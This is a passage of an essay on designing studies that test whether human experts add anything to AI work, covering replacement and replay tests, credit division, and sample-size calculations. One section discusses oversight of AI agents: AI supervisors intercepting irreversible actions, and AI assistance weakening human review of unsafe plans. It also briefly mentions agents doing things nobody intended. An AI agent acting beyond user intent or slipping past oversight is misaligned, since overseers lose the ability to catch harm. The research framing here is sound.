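The result depends heavily on which AI we choose. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, gave AI "students" up to ten attempts at each problem. On olympiad mathematics, the students solved 44% of the problems by simply retrying, 49% when they commented on their own mistakes, and 61% with comments from the best available AI "teacher". If we replaced a human expert with the AI's comments on itself, the expert could look indispensable when a better AI adviser would have done just as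 well. (The 61% is slightly flattering, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results.)

But the second AI may overlook the same things as the one it advises. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) measures this overlap with the Q-statistic, which is 0 when two judges' mistakes are unrelated and approaches 1 when they are right and wrong on the same questions. The average was 0.86 among AI models, 0.39 among people and 0.55 in mixed groups.

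Shared blind spots also affect how well an AI can review another AI's work. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and asked AI models to repair them. When one of these models, Gemini 3 Flash, compared a successful repair with a failed one, it recognised the successful repair 88% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, but only 72% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback. A second AI may therefore be least useful on the problems where the first one needs help.

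A person won't necessarily do better than a second AI. In the venture-forecasting tournament described earlier, adding a second AI slightly improved the best model's forecasts, but adding the best human expert didn't. The 8-problem difference in the example also depends on which second AI was used. If next year's model solved 55 with the same first AI, none of the gain would be specific to the person, so the test has to be repeated with each new generation of models.

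### Take the remark away

The first two tests compare whole arrangements. The replay test looks at each of the person's interventions:

1. Record the work so that it can restart from the moment before each intervention.
2. Restart the AI from that moment many times with the intervention.
3. Restart it equally often without the intervention.
4. Compare how often the AI succeeds.

One run without the remark isn't enough to show whether the remark mattered, because AI systems can give different results each time. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) restarted 536 failed runs by groups of AI agents. An unguided restart reproduced the same failure only 68% of the time, and up to three unguided restarts solved 6.9% of the tasks. A single correction at a suspicious step solved 20.2%, so the correction helped, but luck could have solved about a third as many tasks.

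Canale and Soulis subtracted this luck. They restarted the agent with its original action as often as with the corrected one, using the unchanged restarts as a placebo. When they restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. They then tested 13 AI models on finding and correcting mistakes. The best model brought the success rate to 55.8%, 51.3 points above the placebo rate at the steps it had chosen.

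A handful of restarts isn't enough to show that a step had no effect. In *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), 69.5% of the steps had no measured effect, but each comparison used few runs. Where neither version ever succeeded, the data could rule out only a difference of more than 63 percentage points. Even if a remark raised the chance of success from zero to 50%, three runs that included it would all fail one time in eight.

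Looking for traces of what the person said in the final product can miss remarks that influenced it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a step can have almost no direct effect and still have a large total effect, because it changes what the AI decides later. If a mathematician says "try the two-dimensional case first", the finished proof may contain nothing about two dimensions, but the replay test would still detect that the remark mattered.

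### "Try again"

The generic-prompt test replaces each of the person's messages with a standard one, such as "try again." This separates the effect of what the person said from the effects of encouragement and of another attempt. Jarred Sumner's messages to Claude about the Riemann hypothesis were already close to generic, so the test would hardly have changed them.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues did something similar with planted errors. The AI that planted the errors also gave the feedback, so the feedback was always accurate. The table shows how often the models repaired the errors.

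| What the model was told | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B (small) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the error | 86% | 49% |
| That there was an error | 90% | 60% |
| What the error was | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

For both models, about a third of the benefit came from learning that something was wrong. So a bare "try again" or a rejection in the approval-only test can help by implying that the last answer was bad.

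Feedback from real users also seemed to help. Gemini resolved the problem users had complained about in 89% of cases when given the complaint and in 70% without it. These figures are less reliable, because a model given a complaint will be better at addressing it whether or not the complaint was justified. The automatic scoring also agreed only weakly with human annotators.

Other experiments differ on how much the content of feedback matters. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), AI models translated ordinary language into formal logic, and specific corrections raised their accuracy by 9.6 to 26.5 points more than only telling them that the answer was wrong and to try again. In the four kinds of task that Cupiał and colleagues used, retrying alone produced 43% to 56% of the improvement that students made with the best teacher. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025)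 found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini reached their best scores on a puzzle when they could save their progress and simply try again.

If we send "try again" at the moments when the person spoke, the timing still reflects whatever the person knew about when the AI was going wrong. Another arm of the experiment could send the same message at fixed intervals, and the difference in results would show how much the person's timing contributed.

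The invented example has no arm in which the AI receives generic prompts. If the AI had solved 50 problems in such an arm, only 5 of the 8 extra problems would depend on what the person said.

### Dividing the credit

The effect of one intervention can depend on another. Suppose a proof needs two hints together. Removing either one makes the proof fail, so each hint seems to deserve all the credit. But adding either one alone doesn't help, so each also seems to deserve none. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes the same problem for pairs of mistakes by AI agents and uses *Shapley values* to resolve it. To calculate them, we add the contributors one at a time, record how much each one changes the result, and average over all possible orders.

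For example, two experts, Ana and Ben, each have one hint for an AI. Over many runs, the AI succeeds 40% of the time with no hint, 50% with Ana's, 40% with Ben's and 70% with both. Together, the hints raise the success rate by 30 percentage points.

- If Ana goes first, she adds 10 points and Ben adds 20.
- If Ben goes first, he adds nothing and Ana adds 30.

Ana's Shapley value is (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points, and Ben's is (20 + 0) / 2 = 10. Two hints that are useless alone would each get half the credit. Shah tested the method on a simulated failure that required two mistakes and also included a third, irrelevant step. The method gave the mistakes 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant step about zero.

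We can divide the 55 problems between the person and the AI in the same way. The person adds 10 when they go first and 15 when they go second, so their Shapley value is the average, 12.5, and the AI's is 42.5. But if the two together had solved only 40, no more than the AI alone, the person's value would still be (10 + 0) / 2 = 5. A positive Shapley value therefore doesn't show a joint advantage. It is a way to share a prize. The 15 and the 8 are much better measures of what would be lost without the person.

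Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, ask whether credit should also take into account other ways in which someone could have reached the same result. They prove that it can't under basic fairness conditions, which require the shares to add up to the value of the result and overlapping contributions to earn no extra credit when considered together. Under such a rule, an expert who supplied the key idea keeps the credit even if the AI would have found it an hour later. The replacement and replay tests would show that the expert was unnecessary. These conclusions can both be right, because the rule assigns credit for what happened, while the tests examine what would have happened without the expert.

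Doron-Arad and Mossel also show that dividing credit this way can reward bad choices. Suppose a researcher can get an excellent result with a colleague's method or a poor one with their own. If the colleague gets all the credit for the excellent result, the researcher earns more credit from the poor one. If laboratories paid people for their measured share of joint work, some might well reject the AI's good ideas and use worse ones of their own.

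### When people choose to step in

An expert who steps in only when the AI is in trouble can look harmful in the records. Suppose the AI alone solves 90% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, and an expert's help raises its success on hard problems to 40%. If the expert helps with all the hard problems and none of the easy ones, the records show 40% success with help and 90% without it, even though the help doubled the success rate on hard problems.

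Experienced users seem to choose when to intervene. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, compared with new users, they more often let the agent proceed without checking each action, but also more often interrupt it when something looks unusual.

The opposite bias is also possible if people speak up only when they are sure of the answer. In Canale and Soulis's study, AI models that chose to correct the final step of a failed run succeeded 90% of the time, because they chose it when a single action was missing at the end. When the experimenters forced one model to correct the final step of every run, its score fell from 45 points above the placebo to 28.

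The replay test avoids the worst of this, since it compares the same moment with and without the remark. But it shows only what the person adds at the moments they choose to comment. It also works less well for long conversations, because once we remove the first remark, the AI may write a different draft that the person's later comments no longer fit. The original expert can't easily write new ones, because they already know how the work turned out. We could instead decide at random, during the work, which of the expert's remarks reach the AI, so that the expert can respond to whatever happens next.

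The replacement test is harder to interpret if the AI has learned from the expert's published work. A chemist might publish a clever technique in 2020 and suggest it to an AI in 2026, while a second AI with no access to her suggests it as well. By the replacement test, she added nothing. That is a reasonable conclusion about whether the project needed her to take part, but it overlooks where the idea came from. Problems that depend on unpublished or very recent ideas would give her a better chance to show what she can still add.

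### What oversight is worth

The person who could only approve or reject raised the score from 40 to 42. The AI alone gave 60 wrong answers, and if the approver rejected 45 of the remaining 58, only 13 would get through. For bridge designs or drug doses, that could matter far more than 15 extra solutions, but a count of problems solved would show almost none of this benefit.

Oversight matters especially for AI agents because they can act as well as answer. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* warns that with less human oversight, agents have more room to misread what users want and do things nobody intended. To measure how much harm an overseer prevents, we need to count harmful actions, including rare ones. For example, an engineer who can shut down a power station may need to do so once in thirty years, and all four tests would show no contribution from the engineer on any other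 day.

Canale and Soulis did measure prevention, though their supervisors were AI models. Each supervisor watched an agent work and could replace one action, such as an irreversible refund, before it took effect. The best supervisor raised the success rate of runs that were heading for failure by 45.5 points, and interfered with only 2 of the 25 runs that were going well. Skill at explaining a failure afterwards was not always enough to prevent one. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45 points when it knew that the run had failed, but 31 when it had to intervene during the run.

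Making oversight more collaborative can also weaken it. In the study by Shi and colleagues, groups of three people judged 90% of detailed unsafe plans correctly without AI help, and 81% or 85% with it, depending on the kind of help. AI help made the groups better at recognising safe plans. But if an overseer's main job is to stop dangerous plans, an independent judgement may be more useful than one reached with AI.

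Responsibility doesn't follow the size of the contribution either. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that a record of who influenced what can help people decide who is responsible, but can't settle the question. A doctor who signs an AI's correct diagnosis may have added nothing to it, but the patient still has someone who can explain the decision and answer for a mistake. People may readily accept this role. In an experiment in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants rated their own responsibility at 47.8 on average when their teammate was an AI and 40.8 when it was another person.

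## What study would show that joint work reaches further?

Most tests of AI leave people out. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue for more *centaur evaluations*, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together and get a joint score. They expect developers to improve whatever the tests measure, so they hope these evaluations will steer AI development toward helping people rather than replacing them.

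Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a web page about the project, writes the score as

Y = f(K, L)

where K is the amount of computing and L is the number of minutes of human time. The AI-alone baseline is f(K, 0), and the person alone scores f(0, L). At a matched budget, it pays to move a dollar from computing to human time if

(score gained per extra minute) / (price of a minute) > (score gained per extra unit of computing) / (price of a unit)

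A study should test several amounts of human time, such as one hour and ten hours. An expert's first minute may add nothing, because the expert has to read the problem before saying anything useful.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, make a similar proposal and answer the usual objections that studies with people are slow and expensive, that people vary too much for others to reproduce the results, and that good collaboration is partly a matter of opinion. They suggest sharing infrastructure, reserving the largest studies for systems close to release, and combining questionnaires with counts, such as how many errors people catch. The objection about opinion matters least here, because a joint advantage depends only on the quality of the result.

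Cost is a more serious problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using AI models that imitate people for early tests, although they warn that such models probably underrepresent people's biases and fatigue. These models wouldn't work for this question, because if one improved the result, that would show that a second AI can help, not that a person can.

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models as advisers to a weaker AI, which stood in for a human worker. On five of seven work tasks, the model that did best by itself was not the best adviser. On average, only one model's advice led to better results than no advice. Human workers might respond differently, but a study should still let the people working with AI use a different model from the one tested alone.

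### A test that AI could hardly pass

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a centaur evaluation of programming that includes all the arms. Its 45 participants, students and recent graduates, each did two tasks alone and two with a coding agent.

| Who did the tasks | Solved |
|---|---|
| People alone | 18.9% |
| AI alone, one attempt | 0.7% |
| AI alone, best of ten attempts | 3.1% |
| People with AI | 31.1% |

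This is a joint advantage of 12 percentage points. The pairs used more than four times as many tokens as a single attempt by the AI, but that doesn't explain the gain, since ten attempts used about twice as many tokens as a pair and still solved only 3.1%. (Neither comparison counts the cost of the person's time, which averaged 47 minutes.)

However, Luo and colleagues chose the tasks so that AI would fail. They kept a type of task only if their main AI model solved at most 5% of the trial versions and no other leading model solved more than 10%. The results show that people could help with such tasks in mid-2025, but not how common such tasks are. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs a person depends on the model, and that better agents may solve some of these tasks alone.

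### New problems and a fair opponent

Experimenters testing the wider claim should choose problems without regard to whether AI fails at them. For example, specialists could submit several hundred questions they are working on, and the experimenters could draw a random sample. Some of the questions would be easy for AI, and these should stay in the study because we want to know how often people help.

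The problems should be new, so that neither arm can look up the answers, and the answers should be checkable later. Unpublished laboratory results would work, as would conjectures whose proofs a program can check.

The next choice is how much the AI may do alone. If an AI system solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives its chance of at least one success in 100 as

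1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A matched budget has to allow for these extra attempts. Suppose each arm gets $2,000, an attempt costs $10, and the AI alone has a 2% chance of success per attempt. The AI alone can make 200 attempts, which gives it a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. If the pair spends half its money on an expert, it can make only 100 attempts, so the expert has to raise the chance per attempt to almost 4% for the pair to match the AI alone.

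Even with a reliable way to recognise the right answer, the calculation fails if the AI averages 2% because it always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the rest, since more attempts would then gain nothing. In the programming test, if attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every problem, ten tries would have raised the AI's score from 0.7% to about 6.5%, but it reached only 3.1%. The study therefore has to run the extra attempts instead of estimating their results.

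I would let the AI's developers set up the AI-alone arm and offer them a prize for winning. They could add tools, checking programs, other AI models and standing instructions, and tune these on practice problems. People who believe in joint work could prepare the pairs in the same way. Neither side could then easily blame a loss on poor preparation. The study would also include the approval-only and replacement arms described earlier.

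The AI must stay the same throughout the study. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run experiments on how AI affects human performance, and found that model updates during a study were a recurring problem. One remedy is for the developer to keep a fixed version available until the study ends.

### Experts who have practised

The participants should be leading specialists, since the claim is about the frontier. They should also know the AI well, because supporters of joint work are usually talking about how well people will use AI after a few more years of practice. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that studies often confuse this with how well people use AI now.

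The experts could practise for several weeks on problems with known answers, and see the answer after each one. Berger and colleagues point out that an average over all trials can hide what people learn, and that later trials reflect it better. The study should therefore score only the work done after practice.

Each expert would work on some problems alone and on others with AI, in random order, so that differences in talent largely cancel out. But people willing to work without AI are getting harder to find. According to the post *Cyborg evals*, METR, which measures AI abilities, reported in February 2026 that 30% to 50% of surveyed developers were withholding some tasks from its study because they didn't want to do them without AI. If people withhold the tasks where AI helps most, the study will underestimate how much it helps.

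Another post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests estimating how long people working alone would need, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter, instead of having them do the work. But it also says that both people and AI are bad at such estimates. I would rather assign the problems and pay people to do them alone, but keep this group small if a pilot shows that the AI is far ahead of them.

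### How many problems?

Before the study starts, the experimenters should publicly register the main measure, the number of problems and the comparison they will make. Suppose the better single arm solves 60% of the problems and the pair solves 66%. The usual formula for the number of problems in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's "power"). This gives

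n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2244) / 0.0036 ≈ 1,010

Few frontier fields could supply 1,010 new problems for each arm. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants.

Giving both arms the same problems helps a lot. Problems that both solve or both fail don't affect the difference, so what matters is the share d that only one of them solves. For a difference of δ, the number of problems is about

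n = 7.84 × (d − δ²) / δ²

If 9% of the problems are solved only by the pair and 3% only by the AI alone, d is 12% and the study needs about 250 problems. If the figures are 18% and 12%, d is 30% and it needs about 650. Giving both arms the same problems doesn't reduce the number each arm needs if success in one arm is unrelated to success in the other.

Graded scores help too, because pass-or-fail results don't show how close each attempt came. If quality follows a bell curve, a rise in the pass rate from 60% to 66% corresponds to a shift of 0.16 standard deviations. Detecting that shift from graded scores takes about 620 problems per arm. If both arms work on the same problems and their scores correlate at 0.7, about 190 problems are enough. But the grades have to measure real progress, and a proof that is nine-tenths complete may be worth nothing.

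Results from the same expert tend to be alike, which reduces the saving. If 19 experts each do ten of the 190 problems, and the correlation between results from the same expert is 0.1, the data provide only as much information as about 100 independent problems. It is better to have many experts do a few problems each.

Choosing what to compare after seeing the data also distorts the result. Suppose people alone and AI alone both have a true success rate of 60%, and each tries 100 problems. The higher of the two scores will average about 63% by luck, so comparing the human-AI team with whichever did better will understate the team's gain by about 3 points. Trying five ways of working together and reporting only the best overstates the gain. If all five are equally good, the winner will look almost 6 points better than it is, on average.

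The experimenters can avoid the first problem by requiring the pair to beat each single arm in a separate test. They can avoid the second by using a pilot to choose the best way of working together, then testing that method on new problems.

### Looking at the best results

Comparing averages may miss the rare, exceptional results that supporters of joint work have in mind. Suppose that projects by AI alone score 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that joint projects score 58, with a standard deviation of 15. If a discovery needs a score above 90 and the scores follow bell curves, AI alone makes about one discovery in 1,000 projects, while joint work makes about 16.

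To compare the best results fairly, each arm should submit one answer per problem, because an arm that submits a hundred is more likely to include an outstanding one. Judges who don't know where the answers came from can then rank them. If each arm submits 200 answers, the top 10% contains 40 answers. We would expect 20 of them from each arm if the arms were equally good, and the pairs would need at least 27 for a statistically significant lead.

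The rarer the achievement, the less we can learn about it from a study. The top 1% contains only four answers, and even if the arms are equally good, all four will come from the same arm one time in eight. A study of this size could show that pairs produce very good work more often, but it probably couldn't show that they make more once-in-a-decade discoveries.

### Do people know anything the AI doesn't?

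Before paying for hundreds of expert projects, we can check past decisions for signs that people have something to add. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for this:

1. Find pairs of patients who look identical in the recorded data.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' decisions.
3. Count the errors, and repeat the coin tosses 1,000 times.
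4. See how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones.

If doctors know nothing beyond the recorded data, swapping should make no difference on average. Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors made the right choice between admitting and discharging a patient 55% of the time, while a simple rule based on nine recorded facts could reach 79%. (The doctors were being careful. They sent home only about 1% of the patients who needed care, compared with 27% under that rule.)

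Among 500 identical-looking pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 21 pairs and removed them in 2. A split this uneven would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001), so the doctors knew something beyond the nine facts, even though they were less accurate overall.

An AI that read the whole medical record might have that information too. For a modern system, we could instead match cases to which the AI gave the same probability and test whether the experts' opinions still predict the outcomes. Alur and colleagues describe a positive result as necessary but not sufficient for joint advantage, because the pair still has to use what the expert knows.

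In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure how much such knowledge could be worth. They calculate the best possible payoff from decisions based on the AI's prediction alone, then the best possible payoff when the human's information is added. The difference is the value of that information.

One of their examples is whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet is a loss of 100, and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50. Suppose the AI predicts a 40% chance of rain. The average loss is 0.6 × 50 = 30 if we take the umbrella and 0.4 × 100 = 40 if we leave it, so we should take it. Now suppose a person looks at the sky and reports whether it is dark or clear. On half of such days it is dark and the chance of rain is 70%, and on the other half it is clear and the chance is 10%. If we take the umbrella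 only when the sky is dark, the average loss falls from 30 to 12.5, so the person's report is worth 17.5.

But if a dark sky meant a 45% chance of rain and a clear one 35%, the report would make the forecast more accurate but have no value for our decision, because we should take the umbrella whenever the chance is above a third. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, raise this problem with tests like that of Alur and colleagues. They examined 25 combinations of a radiologist and a condition visible on chest X-rays. When the threshold for acting was a 50% probability, the radiologist's opinion had some value for decisions in all 25. When the threshold was 83%, it had value in only 7, although the radiologists knew as much as before.

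Guo and colleagues' method can also measure how much useful information a pair fails to use. In data on detecting faked videos, the AI's predictions captured about 65% of the value of all the available information, and unaided people's judgments captured 15%. The judgments of people who saw the AI's predictions captured only 30%.

The method may also help people choose an AI partner. In an experiment with 421 people who estimated house prices, Guo and colleagues compared two AI models of nearly equal accuracy. One used two facts that people couldn't interpret, so its advice could add more to what they knew. That advice reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, and the other model's advice reduced them by 6.0. When the display also highlighted where the AI had information that people lacked, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3. These reductions are relative to people working alone, and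 the experimenters designed the models to differ in this way.

Both methods need many past cases with known outcomes, which a frontier field may not have. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends the search for unused information to ordinary text, so a similar analysis might one day cover laboratory notebooks. But a chemist who has never predicted outcomes better than the AI could still have an excellent idea halfway through a project. A negative result therefore gives reason to expect little from combining judgments, but it doesn't rule out joint discovery.

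### Repeating the study with each new model

One study can't show whether a joint advantage will last, so experimenters would have to repeat it with each generation of AI. They should keep some of the old problems, and access to the old models, to see what has changed. They also need new problems, because if a newer AI solves 98% of the old ones alone, a person can add at most 2 percentage points.

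The experimenters must choose the new problems by the same rule as before. If they picked only problems that the latest AI had failed, as Luo and colleagues did, people might seem to add something with every new model. The experts would also need to practise with each new model.

The experimenters should also say in advance how small a gain would be too small to matter. If they chose 3 points, they could interpret the results like this:

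| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The pair beats both single arms in several generations, by a similar amount, and a second AI can't replace the person | Strong support for joint advantage in this field, at this budget |
| The gain falls from 8 points to 4 and then to 0, and the last study rules out a gain of 3 | A temporary advantage |
| Every study rules out a gain of 3 points, and the pairs don't have more of the best results | Evidence against the claim in this field, at this budget |
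| The 95% interval runs from −4 to +12 | No answer yet |

Showing that an advantage is shrinking takes much more data than showing that it exists. Detecting a fall from 8 points to 4 requires about eight times as many problems in each generation as detecting the 8-point gain, because the change is half as large and both measurements are uncertain. A trend over five or six generations would be easier to see, but the answer might come too late to guide anyone's plans. Even a steady gain over six generations wouldn't guarantee a gain in the seventh.

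### When no human can grade the work

The answers may eventually be too difficult for any human to judge. A study could still compare answers that an experiment or a computer can check. A trial can show whether a drug shrinks tumours, and a program can verify a proof that nobody understands. A scientific theory is harder to check directly, but each arm of the study could use its theory to predict the results of a hundred new experiments, and the experimenters could score the predictions.

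Researchers could also test whether the work is useful to others. One group of AI agents would get the theory from the pair, another would get the theory from the AI alone, and both would try to solve the same further problems. This would take longer than asking judges for their opinion, but it wouldn't require judges to understand either theory.

A third option is to use AI judges. Wongchamcharoen and colleagues had a panel of AI models compare pieces of work without knowing which model had produced each one. In a study of joint work, AI judges may miss the same errors as the AI-alone arm, and so mark down people's corrections. The experimenters could estimate this risk by planting errors that human experts had caught and AI had missed, then counting how many the judges found. This test would work only for errors that people can still recognise.

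For some tasks, such as writing a 200-year plan for a city, none of these methods would work. Experimenters could find out which plan people preferred, but not which one was better.
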